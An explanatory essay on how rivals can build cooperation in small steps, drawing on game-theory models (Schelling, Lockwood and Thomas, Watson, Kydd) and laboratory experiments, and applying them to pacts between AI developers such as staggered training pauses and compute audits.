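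The partners need far fewer than 100,000 steps. The profit only has to exceed what a cheater can take at one step, so three payments of $333,333 would be enough. Each partner would then have to be 67% sure that the other won't cheat, compared with 20% for ten payments of $100,000.

Smaller payments require less trust, but the exchange takes longer. At $10 a day, the project would last 274 years. If each step carried even a 0.02% risk that the project would collapse for an unrelated reason, the partners would have about two chances in a billion of finishing, so they would do better to steal the first $10.

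People who hire contractors through the classified ads site Craigslist often pay half in advance and half on completion. The post's guess is that they don't use smaller instalments because each one is a nuisance to arrange. Some contractors take the first half and disappear. Others finish the job because they want repeat clients and recommendations, which may be worth more than one stolen deposit.

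### If a cheater can take everything

Suppose instead that the payments build up in a shared account, which either partner can empty at any time. The profit still comes only at the end. Theft brings $10 at step 1 and $500,000 at step 50,000, which is as much as finishing the project would bring. After step 50,000, theft brings more than finishing would, reaching $1 million at the last step.

Partners who compared the gain from stealing with the final profit, and thought no further ahead, would keep paying until about halfway, when one would steal half a million dollars from the other.

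Partners who did think ahead would never start. Each knows that both will try to empty the account at the last step, so neither will earn the profit. Neither then gains anything by waiting at the step before, when stealing would bring everything the other has paid in. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, back to the first $10.

The small steps fail here because the stake is everything that side has paid so far, not just $10. Two AI developers could make the same mistake by exchanging details of their security systems a little at a time. Each disclosure might be harmless on its own, but a developer that later turned on its rival could use them all.

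The last step shows how much the three versions differ. The table assumes that the other partner pays.

| Version of the exchange | Gain from paying at the last step | Gain from cheating at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Each step pays out at once | $5 | $10 |
| Profit at the end, earlier payments safe | $500,000 | $10 |
| Profit at the end, whole account exposed | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

Splitting an exchange into small steps limits how much a partner can lose to cheating, as long as what was exchanged in earlier steps is safe. It also shortens the wait for retaliation, as long as someone notices the cheating. But it doesn't make completing a step more rewarding compared with cheating on it, and it doesn't give the partners anything to lose after the last step if they know which step is last. To have a reason not to cheat at the end, they need either an end date that neither can predict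 or a reward that each gets only if it finishes its own part.

Two developers who each postpone a training run by two weeks get the benefit of the delay as it happens. Their position is most like the exchange in which each step brings its benefit at once, so they have to rely on uncertainty about when the exchange will end. A jointly built inspection centre would be more like the project that brings benefits only when complete, if neither developer could use it without contributing its full share.

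### What Schelling claimed

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) claims less for small steps than the post does. In Schelling's example, two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither can steal from the other, but a party that waits for the other to give first can then keep its own money. If both expect this, they may never reach an agreement.

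If rivals give in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one instalment at a time. Schelling concluded that this takes most of the risk out of the first contribution, but he didn't claim that it removes the temptation to skip the last one.

In his account, many agreements hold because cheating would put future ones at risk. He suggested that parties who will never meet again could imitate this by dividing a single deal into parts. The imitation is imperfect because a divided deal has a last instalment, while a continuing relationship may have no foreseeable end.

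Schelling advised parties to look for minor matters to settle as practice before a major negotiation. A record of successful deals also makes it easier to propose the next one, since each side can expect the other to compromise and making an offer no longer looks overeager. But he worried that the minor matters could run out. He thought that if East and West settled everything except the permanent division of territory and weapons, they might find it hard even to open talks on that.

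Schelling also recommended dividing threats, which matters for any scheme in small steps because each side has to believe that the other will retaliate. In his example, a government that threatens to cut off all foreign aid if the recipient misuses any of it may not be believed, because the break would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, a few cuts can show that the threat is real without doing much damage.

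But the recipient has to be able to see the penalty. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which sent aid to Europe after the Second World War, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. It hadn't decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. That made the threat hard to believe. Two developers who plan to retaliate by shortening their next delay would likewise have to agree beforehand how long that delay would otherwise be.

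A cheater can also proceed in small steps. Schelling pointed out that someone facing a single large threat can break the rule bit by bit, so that no one offence seems to justify carrying out the threat. A developer that has promised a two-week delay might start training one day early, then two days early the next time. Its rival would be unlikely to abandon the whole scheme over one day, but if it does nothing, the developer has good reason to continue.

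Permanent retaliation, which the calculations above assume, is therefore least believable when the steps are smallest. A proportionate penalty, such as starting one's own next run early by the same number of days, is more believable, but it deters a large offence less than ending the scheme would.

### Why steps that can't be undone make cooperation gradual

A donor to the Red Cross can't take the money back if another donor stops giving. In economists' models of such contributions, it matters who pays when and what each side has left to offer.

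*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns paying towards a project until they finish it. If they never finish it, they lose whatever they have paid. The model has only one equilibrium outcome, in which the partners may fail to complete a project even if it is worth more to them than it costs.

Suppose a project costs $2 million and is worth $1.5 million to each partner on completion, so each could again gain $500,000 by splitting the cost equally. The discount factor is 0.9 per turn. If only $150,000 remains to be paid, the partner whose turn it is will pay it, because waiting one turn for the other to pay would reduce the value of its $1.5 million benefit by the same amount. At each earlier turn, a partner will also pay no more than it would lose from a delay. These payments total at most $1.5 million, the project's value to one partner,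 so the $2 million project never starts, even though it is worth $3 million to the two of them.

Admati and Perry compared this with a version in which the partners pay only if their pledges cover the full cost. That version works like an assurance contract and produces the efficient outcome. So if someone can enforce the pledges, collecting money in stages can do worse than collecting pledges all at once.

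*Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step* (Samejima, 2020) considers partners whose only binding commitment is a promise to pay a stated amount once that amount would complete the project. Samejima argues that this promise favours the partner who makes it, even though it looks generous, presumably because the other partner then has to pay the rest.

Marx and Matthews (2000) reach more hopeful results for a project that can yield benefits as it grows, with any number of people contributing at the same time. Very patient contributors can come close to the best possible outcome, even if each sees only the total and not who gave what. But if completion brings no extra bonus, a known last round still removes the reason to contribute in all the earlier ones, as Lockwood and Thomas (2002) point out in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*.

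Lockwood and Thomas ask how fast two sides can increase their cooperation if neither can ever reduce it. This rule protects each side, because the other can't withdraw what it has already given. But it also weakens retaliation, because a side that has been cheated can only refuse to give more.

If both sides gave everything at once, neither would have anything left to withhold if the other cheated, so each would do better to give nothing and benefit from the other's contribution. Each side therefore has to hold something back to reward the other's next contribution.

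Suppose each donor in the Red Cross example values every dollar the charity receives at 75 cents, whoever gave it. If both give $1 million, each values the $2 million total at $1.5 million and so gains $500,000. But a donor loses 25 cents on every dollar it gives, so its only reason to give is to keep the other donor giving.

For payoffs like these, Lockwood and Thomas find that nobody gives anything unless the discount factor is above one-third. Above that level, their formula for the best equal schedule produces these gifts:

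| Gift from each donor | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $630,000 | $333,000 |
| Second | $233,000 | $222,000 |
| Third | $86,000 | $148,000 |
| Fourth | $32,000 | $99,000 |
| Total after four | $981,000 | $802,000 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a donor that withheld its first gift would save about $157,000 and lose exactly that much in later gains. A larger first gift would tempt it to cheat. The total given approaches $1 million but never reaches it, because a donor would have no reason to make a final gift.

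This schedule starts with the largest step, whereas an iterated trust kickstarter starts with the smallest. Starting with smaller gifts would only delay the benefits, and no other schedule of equal gifts that both donors would keep to delivers more by any point. So in this model, two sides that know each other's payoffs have no reason to start small and build up. Any reason to do so must come from something the model leaves out, above all doubt about whether the other side wants to cooperate.

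Two sides that can reverse their cooperation don't have to build it up gradually for this reason either. With the same payoffs, they need the same patience (a discount factor of at least one-third), but they can cooperate fully from the start because each can threaten to stop.

An AI developer can resume a paused training run, so two developers could in principle begin with a long pause. A developer would find it much harder to take back security methods it had given to a rival, or to replace chips it had destroyed. Lockwood and Thomas give disarmament as a similar example, since complex weapons are difficult to rebuild. They expect cooperation to be gradual whenever reversing it would be very expensive, even if it is possible.

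### When cooperation stops short

The two donors can get as close as they like to full cooperation because an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have already given. In many cases, though, each further step is a bigger sacrifice than the last. Lockwood and Thomas show that the two sides may then stop well short of the level of cooperation that would be best for both.

In one of their examples, a side that cooperates at level *c* gives the other a benefit of *c* in every step and loses *c*²/2 itself. Both would do best at level 1, where each nets ½ per step. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best they can do is start at 0.4 and rise towards 0.8.

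At level 0.8, a side loses 0.8 for each unit of a small further increase. In return, the other side makes its next increase, which is worth 1 for each unit but counts as only 0.8 because it comes one step later. Above that level, a side would lose more than 0.8 for each unit, so neither side goes further, although both would gain if both did.

The loss in this example is small. At level 0.8 each side gets 0.48 per step instead of 0.5. The loss is larger at a discount factor of 0.5, because the sides can't get past level 0.5, where each gets 0.375. The loss disappears as the sides become more patient.

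Patience doesn't help if most of the benefit arrives only when the other side has cooperated fully. Suppose two states are scrapping their missiles, and each would feel much safer once the other had scrapped its last one. In a similar example by Lockwood and Thomas, full cooperation would give each side a payoff of 1.5 per step, but even extremely patient sides get only about 0.5. A state that scraps its last missile gets nothing in return, because its rival has no more to scrap. Each state therefore keeps some missiles, and neither gets the large benefit.

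The partners building a project together avoided this problem because a partner who skipped the last payment also lost its profit. The two states could try to copy that arrangement by making a reward for each state, such as the end of trade sanctions, depend on whether it takes its final step. They would need a third party that both trusted to provide the reward.

Lockwood and Thomas also consider sides that take turns, as rivals often do, instead of moving together. Taking turns narrows what they can achieve, but the difference becomes negligible as they grow more patient. The two sides also don't have to contribute equally. When payoffs are proportional to contributions, as they are for the two donors, the sides can share the gains unevenly, within limits, without reducing the total.

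Some irreversible steps strengthen the threat of retaliation. In the trade model by Chisik (1998), two countries lower their tariffs, and firms in each respond by specialising and investing in factories that serve the other country's market. The countries can raise tariffs again at any time, but the firms can't recover their investments. A trade war therefore becomes more costly with every year of open trade, so the countries can sustain lower tariffs than they could at the start.

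Here the steps can deepen over time even if both countries know each other's payoffs, because each step gives them more to lose. A pause in AI training doesn't create this mutual dependence by itself, since two developers could pause and then resume work separately without depending on each other any more than before.

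## Can small steps show whether a rival is trustworthy?

Lockwood and Thomas's two donors know each other's payoffs, so a small first gift would teach them nothing. An AI developer, however, doesn't know its rival's "type", the economists' term for whether the rival is trustworthy and prefers lasting mutual cooperation to cheating, or is untrustworthy and prefers to cheat at some point.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe a manager with a similar problem. She doesn't know whether a new employee will shirk, so she could begin with minor assignments, where shirking would do little harm. But if he expects important projects to follow soon, even a bad employee may work hard until they arrive. The manager then learns nothing from the minor assignments, and discovers that he is a bad employee only when he ruins an important project.

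### Starting small to expose a cheat

The economist Joel Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a partnership in which each partner knows whether it is trustworthy itself but not whether the other is. Together they choose how the stakes change over time, and each decides for itself whether to cooperate or betray the other. They start with low stakes and raise them as the partnership survives. Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that two trustworthy partners can cooperate in this way however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

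Watson gave the example of arms treaties, in which two countries usually begin with a small set of issues and add more. A country that wouldn't benefit from long-term cooperation may then cheat early, while it can do little damage. Whether it does depends on how soon it expects the stakes to rise.

### How fast the stakes can rise

Suppose an untrustworthy developer earns 1 per unit of stake in each step if it cooperates. If it cheats, it earns 12 per unit once, and the scheme ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever at constant stakes would be worth 10 per unit, so the developer would rather cheat. A developer that could gain only 8 per unit by cheating would be trustworthy.

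The untrustworthy developer can cheat now for 12, or earn 1 by cooperating now and cheat at the next step. If the stakes rise by 1% in between, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 × 1.01, or 11.91, so it cheats now. If they rise by 10%, waiting is worth 12.88, so it waits.

If cheating earns *g* per unit of stake and the discount factor is *d*, an untrustworthy developer waits to cheat whenever the stakes grow by a factor of more than (*g* − 1)/(*dg*) per step. Hua and Watson derive the same expression for the growth of stakes in their model. With *g* = 12 and *d* = 0.9, the limit is 11/10.8, or growth of about 1.9% a step. Raising the stakes from 1% of their full level to 100% then takes about 250 steps. If each step were a two-week delay to a training run, this would take almost ten years.

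If the stakes rose 10% at each step, reaching full stakes would take about 50 steps. The untrustworthy developer would cooperate until then and cheat at full stakes, because that plan, valued from the first step, is worth 0.46 to it, compared with 0.12 for cheating immediately. The other side would see it keep its word about 50 times and then suffer the largest possible loss.

Shorter steps don't help much, because a developer also gains less by cooperating in each one. Halving the length of each step would bring the number of steps to about 455 and shorten the whole process by only about a tenth.

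The limit is tightest for developers that are only slightly untrustworthy:

| Gain from cheating, per unit of stake | Fastest rise per step | Steps from 1% to full stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0% | about 460 |
| 12 | 1.9% | about 250 |
| 20 | 5.6% | about 85 |
| 100 | 10.0% | about 48 |

A very greedy developer has little interest in the rewards of cooperation, so it will put off cheating only if the stakes are about to rise a lot. One that gains 11 by cheating is almost content to cooperate, so it will put off cheating even if the stakes rise slowly. Rivals therefore have to know roughly how tempted an untrustworthy side would be. If they raise the stakes at a pace meant to catch a developer that gains 20, one that gains 12 will wait to cheat until the stakes are highest.

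These figures illustrate one side's incentive and assume that its partner is certain to cooperate. In Watson's partnership, the partner may also be untrustworthy and may cheat first, which makes waiting less attractive. If there is a 5% chance at each step that the partner cheats, leaving the developer with nothing from that step or any later one, the effect is the same as lowering the developer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.855. The stakes can then rise by 7.2% a step without tempting it to wait, and the climb from 1% takes about 66 steps instead of 250. Watson likewise found that the stakes rise and the types separate faster when both sides have doubts than when only one does.

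The risk of cheating can't stay at 5% a step forever, because a partner becomes more likely to be trustworthy with each step it doesn't cheat. If the partner had a 30% chance of being trustworthy at the start, an untrustworthy one would have cheated by about step 23. Growing 7.2% a step, the stakes could rise fivefold in that time, so the two sides could start at about a fifth of full stakes.

### Why a pessimist can still begin

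A developer might gain by starting with small steps even if it thinks its rival is 99% likely to be untrustworthy. Suppose that the developer gains 1 per unit of stake when the rival cooperates and loses 12 when it cheats, and that the rival knows the developer is trustworthy. At full stakes, the developer would expect to lose far more than it gained. But if the stakes rise at exactly the limit, an untrustworthy rival is indifferent between cheating now and cheating later, so the chance of cheating can be spread over many steps. If that chance is 5% at each step, the developer earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 12, or 0.35 per unit of stake, which makes each step worth taking on its own.

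After about 90 steps, every untrustworthy rival would have cheated, so the developer could be certain that a rival that hadn't cheated was trustworthy, even though it initially put the chance of that at 1%. At each step, the developer only had to bet that its rival wouldn't cheat in that step, not that it was trustworthy. Almost all of the developer's expected gain comes from the steps before an untrustworthy rival cheats.

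Small steps can show whether a rival is trustworthy only if the two sides can choose stakes between none and full. Hua and Watson point out that a partner limited to those two extremes would refuse to begin if trustworthy partners were rare enough.

### When the partners can change the plan

Suppose every untrustworthy rival were expected to cheat at the first step of the 250-step climb. A rival that cooperated would then have proved itself trustworthy, so both sides would skip the remaining 249 steps and move to full stakes. But an untrustworthy rival that expected this would cooperate once and then cheat at full stakes, which yields 10.81 after discounting, compared with 0.12 for cheating at the first step, at 1% of full stakes. The plan therefore exposes untrustworthy rivals only if both sides can commit to its slow pace even after the remaining steps have become pointless.

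Watson found that when partners can hold to a plan, the best plans quickly separate trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. He contrasted this with the path that remains if they can renegotiate.

Hua and Watson study renegotiation in a simpler setting. A principal chooses the stakes at each step, and an agent may be untrustworthy. Untrustworthy agents differ in how much they gain by cheating. In one example, every untrustworthy agent cheats at the first step, and the principal then wants to skip from step 2 to step 30, where the stakes are highest. In another, none of them cheats until step 30. When that step comes, the principal would rather repeat step 29, where everyone still cooperates.

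If the principal cannot renegotiate the plan partway through, it would like the first plan best when it loses more from betrayal than any agent gains, and would prefer the second when it loses less than any untrustworthy agent gains. Neither plan lasts if the principal can renegotiate.

A plan survives if the principal never gains by skipping ahead or stalling. Under such a plan, the stakes rise gradually, and untrustworthy agents cheat and drop out along the way, starting with the greediest. The increase slows over time because a small rise can persuade the remaining agents to wait. Once the last untrustworthy agent has cheated, the stakes stay at their maximum.

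When the steps are very short, Hua and Watson's equations imply that the stakes, as a share of their maximum, always equal the current probability that the agent is trustworthy, raised to the power 1 + *L*. Here *L* is the loss from being cheated divided by the value of lasting cooperation, both at full stakes. The table gives the starting stakes for two values of *L*.

| Initial trust | Starting stakes if *L* = 0.1 | Starting stakes if *L* = 1 |
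|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 25% |
| 30% | 27% | 9% |
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

To the principal, the relationship is worth the same share of the value of lasting full cooperation. If the principal has 30% trust in its partner and *L* is 1, it starts at 9% of full stakes and expects 9% of what it would gain with a partner it fully trusted. At 1% trust, it expects 0.01%. Watson's result that cooperation is possible at any level of trust is correct, but a very suspicious pair may gain too little to cover the cost of a meeting.

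Lower initial trust also means it takes longer to reach full stakes. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, with future benefits discounted at 10% per period, it takes about 83 periods if initial trust is one-third and about 149 if it is one-fifth. They see a similar pattern in venture capital, where investors provide money in stages. Their model predicts a smaller first investment and a longer wait before a public offering when investors find the business harder to judge, and they cite two empirical studies as consistent with this. But investors may also stage payments because they doubt the technology, so the pattern doesn't show that they are screening out cheats.

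### When the doubt is about ability

A trial can teach more when it tests what a partner is able to do. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, Rauch and Watson (1999) model a firm in a rich country looking for a supplier in a poorer one. The firm can start with a trial order or pilot project of whatever size it chooses, and it moves on to a large project if the trial succeeds.

A supplier that can't meet the buyer's standards can't hide this by behaving well for a while. Stakes can rise only so fast when a cheat might be waiting for a bigger order, but that limit doesn't apply here, so the buyer can go from a small order to a large one in a single step. The trial does have to resemble the real work. A buyer who wants ten thousand shirts learns more from an order for fifty shirts than from one for fifty handkerchiefs.

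A two-week delay to a minor AI project would show that a rival's managers can pass on an instruction, but not that they could hold back a flagship model while investors and researchers pressed for its release.

### Kydd's case for costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that states can reassure each other through costly signals, actions that a trustworthy state would take but an untrustworthy one would have too much to lose by imitating. A step that both kinds of state would take is weak evidence of trustworthiness.

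A small step is weak evidence of trustworthiness if untrustworthy rivals are almost as likely to take it as trustworthy ones. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 possible rivals are trustworthy, so trust starts at 30%. If 95% of the trustworthy rivals and 90% of the untrustworthy ones would take an easy step, such as publishing a statement in favour of a pause, then 285 trustworthy rivals and 630 untrustworthy ones would take it. By Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability after new evidence, a rival that takes the step is trustworthy with probability 285/915, or about 31%.

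Now suppose the step is expensive, and only 80% of the 300 trustworthy rivals and 10% of the 700 untrustworthy ones would take it. Then 240 trustworthy and 70 untrustworthy rivals take the step, so the probability that a rival who takes it is trustworthy rises to 240/310, or 77%.

| Step | Trust if the rival takes it | Trust if the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 31% | 18% |
| Costly | 77% | 9% |

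The costly step also has a disadvantage, since one in five trustworthy rivals refuses it and then looks worse than before.

Completing 38 low-stakes steps in a row could in principle also raise trust to 77%, if a tenth of the remaining untrustworthy rivals refused at each step. But a rival that completes the first step because it is waiting for higher stakes will complete the next 37 for the same reason. If untrustworthy rivals behave this way, trust would stay at about 31% however many steps a rival completed.

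Kydd also modelled reassurance as a two-round game in which the first round can have higher or lower stakes than the second. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the game with the payoffs below. Two benign states face a stag hunt, while a hostile state always gains by defecting.

| What happens | Benign state gets | Hostile state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
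| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

These are the payoffs in the second round. In the first, each is multiplied by the first-round stakes.

Suppose each state thinks the other is 30% likely to be benign. A hostile state that pretends to be benign in the first round gives up an amount equal to that round's stakes, whatever the other side does. In return, it has a 30% chance of being able to exploit a benign state for 2 in the second round, an expected gain of 0.6. It will therefore pretend if the first-round stakes are below 0.6 and defect if they are above.

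A benign state risks less by cooperating in the first round. It gains 1 per unit of stake if the other side is benign and loses 1 if it isn't, so at 30% trust it loses an average of 0.4 per unit. It also has a 30% chance of earning 2 from mutual cooperation in the second round, which is again worth 0.6 on average, so it will cooperate at first-round stakes of up to 1.5. At stakes between 0.6 and 1.5, only benign states cooperate, so each side learns whether the other is benign.

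Benign and hostile states lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other side exploits them, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up its own chance to exploit the other side. This is why Kydd could claim in a 2005 book, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

Offensive realists, international relations scholars who believe that states have to assume the worst about each other, object that the right conditions for a signal to show trustworthiness rarely occur. When a state is in danger, sending the signal is too risky even for a benign one, but when it is safe, a hostile one can send it too. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem", since the stakes have to be neither too high nor too low.

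In Kydd's model, there is always a range of stakes that works, but with these payoffs it becomes very narrow when trust is low. At 10% trust, the first-round stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25, and at 1%, between 0.0200 and 0.0204. Two states that knew each other's payoffs exactly could choose stakes within that range, but rivals with little trust in each other are unlikely to know them that well. In a laboratory test of the model, Yoder and Haynes found that benign pairs cooperated less when their initial trust was lower.

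The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds. Kydd sets it aside because states that trust each other enough would have no reason to choose it. But two benign states must still expect the same kind of play from each other before either sends a signal.

### Can a first step be both safe and informative?

Watson and Kydd give different advice, but in both of their models a step reveals something about a rival only if an untrustworthy one would rather cheat now than wait. Watson's partners meet this condition by keeping the next stake close to the current one, and Kydd's states meet it by making the first stake large compared with the second. The first stake can therefore be tiny in both models, as long as the second is tiny too.

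So a scheme can be both safe to begin and informative, but it will be slow. A costly signal is faster but riskier. At 30% trust, a benign state that sends one will be exploited seven times out of ten. The better choice depends on how large an initial loss a developer could withstand and how many steps it expects to have.

Retaliation makes early steps safer but less informative. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which strict reciprocity, as in tit-for-tat, gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of their intentions. A state that reciprocates less strictly learns more from the other side's cooperation, but it gives up the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states.

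Two developers that only want a pause to last for the next year can get that without learning who is trustworthy, as long as the threat of retaliation keeps an untrustworthy rival in line for the whole year. But the year's good record may only show that the threat worked, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason to drop the threat or to take a much larger risk on the next step.

Rivals can also choose steps that would be a much greater sacrifice for an untrustworthy party than for a trustworthy one. Yoder and Haynes give the military example of investing mainly in defensive technology, which is a serious sacrifice for a state that wants to expand and a minor one for a state that doesn't. A large donation to safety research would be a poor signal by comparison, because it costs trustworthy and untrustworthy developers the same amount. An untrustworthy developer might even be keener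 to pay if it expected to gain more from its rival's trust.

Opening computing records to an outside assessor could be a better first step for AI developers. A developer with no secret training run would lose little, while one with a secret run would have to stop it or risk exposure. In an invented example where 95% of trustworthy developers and 10% of untrustworthy ones would accept the assessor, acceptance would raise the estimated chance that a developer is trustworthy from 30% to about 80%, and few trustworthy developers would draw suspicion by refusing. The real percentages would depend on how well the assessor could find a hidden run and keep everything else confidential. A trustworthy developer that feared for its trade secrets might refuse and then look untrustworthy.

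The larger the final prize, the less any such step can reveal. In Kydd's game at 30% trust, the first round has to be worth at least 60% as much as the second to show whether a rival is trustworthy. A developer that expects its last model to bring a decisive lead could make large concessions early on, including accepting inspections, and still gain by waiting until the end to defect.

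## What have experiments found about starting small?

In laboratory experiments, people often cooperate while the stakes are small and cheat once the stakes have grown, as an untrustworthy developer would. They still earn more, on average, if they start with a smaller stake. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) reports both patterns among 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin.

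In each of 20 rounds, students played a prisoner's dilemma twice with a new partner. In each game, a player could take some points for herself or give her partner three times as many. She could take 10 points in total over the two games, and a computer chose at random how to divide them. If it put 4 points in the first game and 6 in the second, for example, she could take 4 or give 12, and then take 6 or give 18. Two players would earn 20 points between them if they always took, and 60 if they always gave.

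| Share of the stakes in the second step | Players cooperating in the first step | Players cooperating in the second step | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned the most when the second step was one and a half to two times as large as the first, but only slightly more than with two equal steps. They captured 32% of the possible gain from cooperation with the best step sizes and 28% with equal steps, counting only points above the 20 a pair could earn without cooperating.

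A player risks little by cooperating in a small first step. A large second step gives her more reason to win her partner's confidence, but also more reason to betray it. In games with something at stake in both steps, both players cooperated in the first step 232 times. Only 26 of those pairs cooperated fully in the second step, and in 127 both players defected.

When both players had cooperated in the first step, they cooperated in 28% of their second-step choices, compared with 17% after any other start. Most of their second-step choices were still uncooperative, so a developer in this game would usually have been wrong to take one small kept promise as proof of good faith.

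The students knew that the second step was the last, so players who cared only about money would never have cooperated in it. Andreoni and Samuelson argue that some students cooperated anyway because many people like to cooperate if they think the other person probably will too. This willingness faded with experience, as players cooperated in 20% of second-step choices overall but in only 11% during the last ten rounds.

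### When the players choose the schedule

Rival developers would themselves have to agree on the size of the steps. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson tested this with 66 new students, whom they compared with the 110 students from the earlier experiment. Both players in a pair proposed a way to divide the stakes, and the computer picked one proposal at random.

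Players slowly learned to start small. In the 20-round sessions, the share who favoured a smaller first step rose from 36% at the beginning to 54% by the end. In a 40-round session, it rose from 45% to 64%.

In the last ten rounds, pairs that chose their own stakes earned about 10% more than pairs whose stakes the computer had set, partly because they avoided some of the worst splits. But even when the second step held 40% to 60% of the stakes, they earned about 19% more than earlier pairs given a split in that range.

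Players may have learned something from each other's proposals, since a player whose own proposal lost the draw could see her partner's. In the last ten rounds, players who had proposed a fairly even split and saw that their partner had too were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first step than players who saw that their proposals clashed. The effect didn't appear across all 20 rounds, and people who propose even splits may just be more cooperative. A rival that knew which proposals inspired trust could also copy them.

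### When nobody gains by cheating

Starting small made a much bigger difference in a stag hunt. In July 2010, 256 people in Beijing, most of them students, played one in groups of four. In each round, every player had 20 points and could give either a fixed number of them or nothing. If all four gave, each got back double what they had given. If anyone held back, those who had given lost their points, so the only reason to hold back was the fear that someone else would.

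The experimenters assigned 18 groups to each of three schedules. Every schedule ended with six rounds at the same high stake, which was 14 points in most sessions. Players knew the current stake but not the later stakes or the number of rounds.

| Schedule | Stake in rounds 1–6 | Groups succeeding in round 7 | Groups succeeding in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
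| Low, then a jump | 2 | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Gradual | 2, rising by 2 each round | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

The gap between the gradual schedule and the high one is too large to attribute to chance. The gap between the gradual schedule and the jump is less certain (*p* = 0.06), and the gap between the jump and the high schedule could easily be due to chance. Ten more groups received a larger payment for showing up and then played for the high stake throughout. Three of them succeeded in round 7, which suggests that the gradual groups didn't do better merely because they had more money by then.

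In a group of four, even modest doubts can make cooperation fail. In the first round, about 60% of players gave when the stake was 14, and more than 90% gave when it was 2. If four players each give independently with a probability of 60%, all four will give only 13% of the time, compared with 66% of the time if the probability is 90%. Groups that failed once rarely recovered, partly because members learned only that someone had held back, not how many had.

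About 70% of the groups that faced a sudden jump in the stake had been succeeding at the low stake. When the stake rose from 2 to 14, the share of players who gave fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by about 40 points.

In Watson's theory, the stakes have to rise slowly because a player who intends to cheat may be waiting for a larger prize. Players in the Beijing experiment couldn't profit by waiting to cheat, but raising the stakes slowly still helped, apparently because each success made them more confident about a slightly larger stake. In a follow-up with 24 people, players revised their guesses about one another after each result and mostly acted on those guesses.

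Players who had started small soon lost their extra confidence after changing partners. When the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups at the full stake, 86% of players from the gradual groups gave in the first round, compared with 74% of the others. The difference had disappeared by the next round.

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) studied groups that grow. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice in the group limited what everyone could earn. Each player earned $0.90 if all chose 7 and $0.30 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost $0.30. A pact between AI developers could face the same problem each time another company joined.

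Weber had five groups of 12 students play at full size from the start, and in all five the lowest choice fell to 1. Another 12 groups began with two students and grew to 12, almost always one person at a time. In nine of these groups, newcomers had seen the results of all the earlier rounds. Five of the nine kept the lowest choice at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five kept it at 7. In the other four, the lowest choice ended up at 1.

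In the remaining three groups, newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results, and the lowest choice fell to 1 before the group reached full size. Three groups are too few to settle the matter, and the differences between whole groups are only suggestive. But adding members slowly seems to help only if the newcomers know the existing members have kept their word.

A group that grew repeatedly could also learn to expect decline. In one group, the lowest choice kept falling by 1 when someone joined, and members began to lower their choices in advance. In a related experiment by Weber, four students each managed a group's growth, and all four expanded too quickly at first. Two started again, expanded more slowly, and succeeded.

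### Less favourable results

Small steps don't reliably build trust when one person has to rely on another's goodwill. In an investment game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. In *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008) compared four versions of this game. In the first, the amounts sent could only grow. The other three allowed a single payment, a series of payments that each had to be smaller than the last, or a series of payments of any size the sender chose. They described their results as "mixed".

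Smaller instalments can raise more money, but they may not do so by building trust. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, suggested that instalments might help because they keep a player from giving much more than everyone else, which requires players to watch one another and respond. In *Giving Little by Little* (2007), Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund found that groups gave more to a shared project over several rounds than in one, but the increase didn't depend on whether players could base their gifts on what others had given.

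Gradual change can also be less effective than sudden change once cooperation has failed. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) found that a large subsidy for contributing to a public good did more to revive contributions when it was introduced all at once than when it was phased in. Two developers already racing might likewise need a large change in their incentives before small reciprocal steps could help.

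### A rule that raises its own stakes

In Beijing, the experimenters set each stake. The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed in 1998 that partners could raise the stakes themselves. Under their "raise-the-stakes" rule, an animal begins by investing a little in its partner, for example by grooming it briefly. It invests more whenever the partner matches or exceeds its last investment, and cuts back if the partner gives less. In their computer simulations, the rule did well against a fixed list of other strategies, including some designed to give slightly less than they received.

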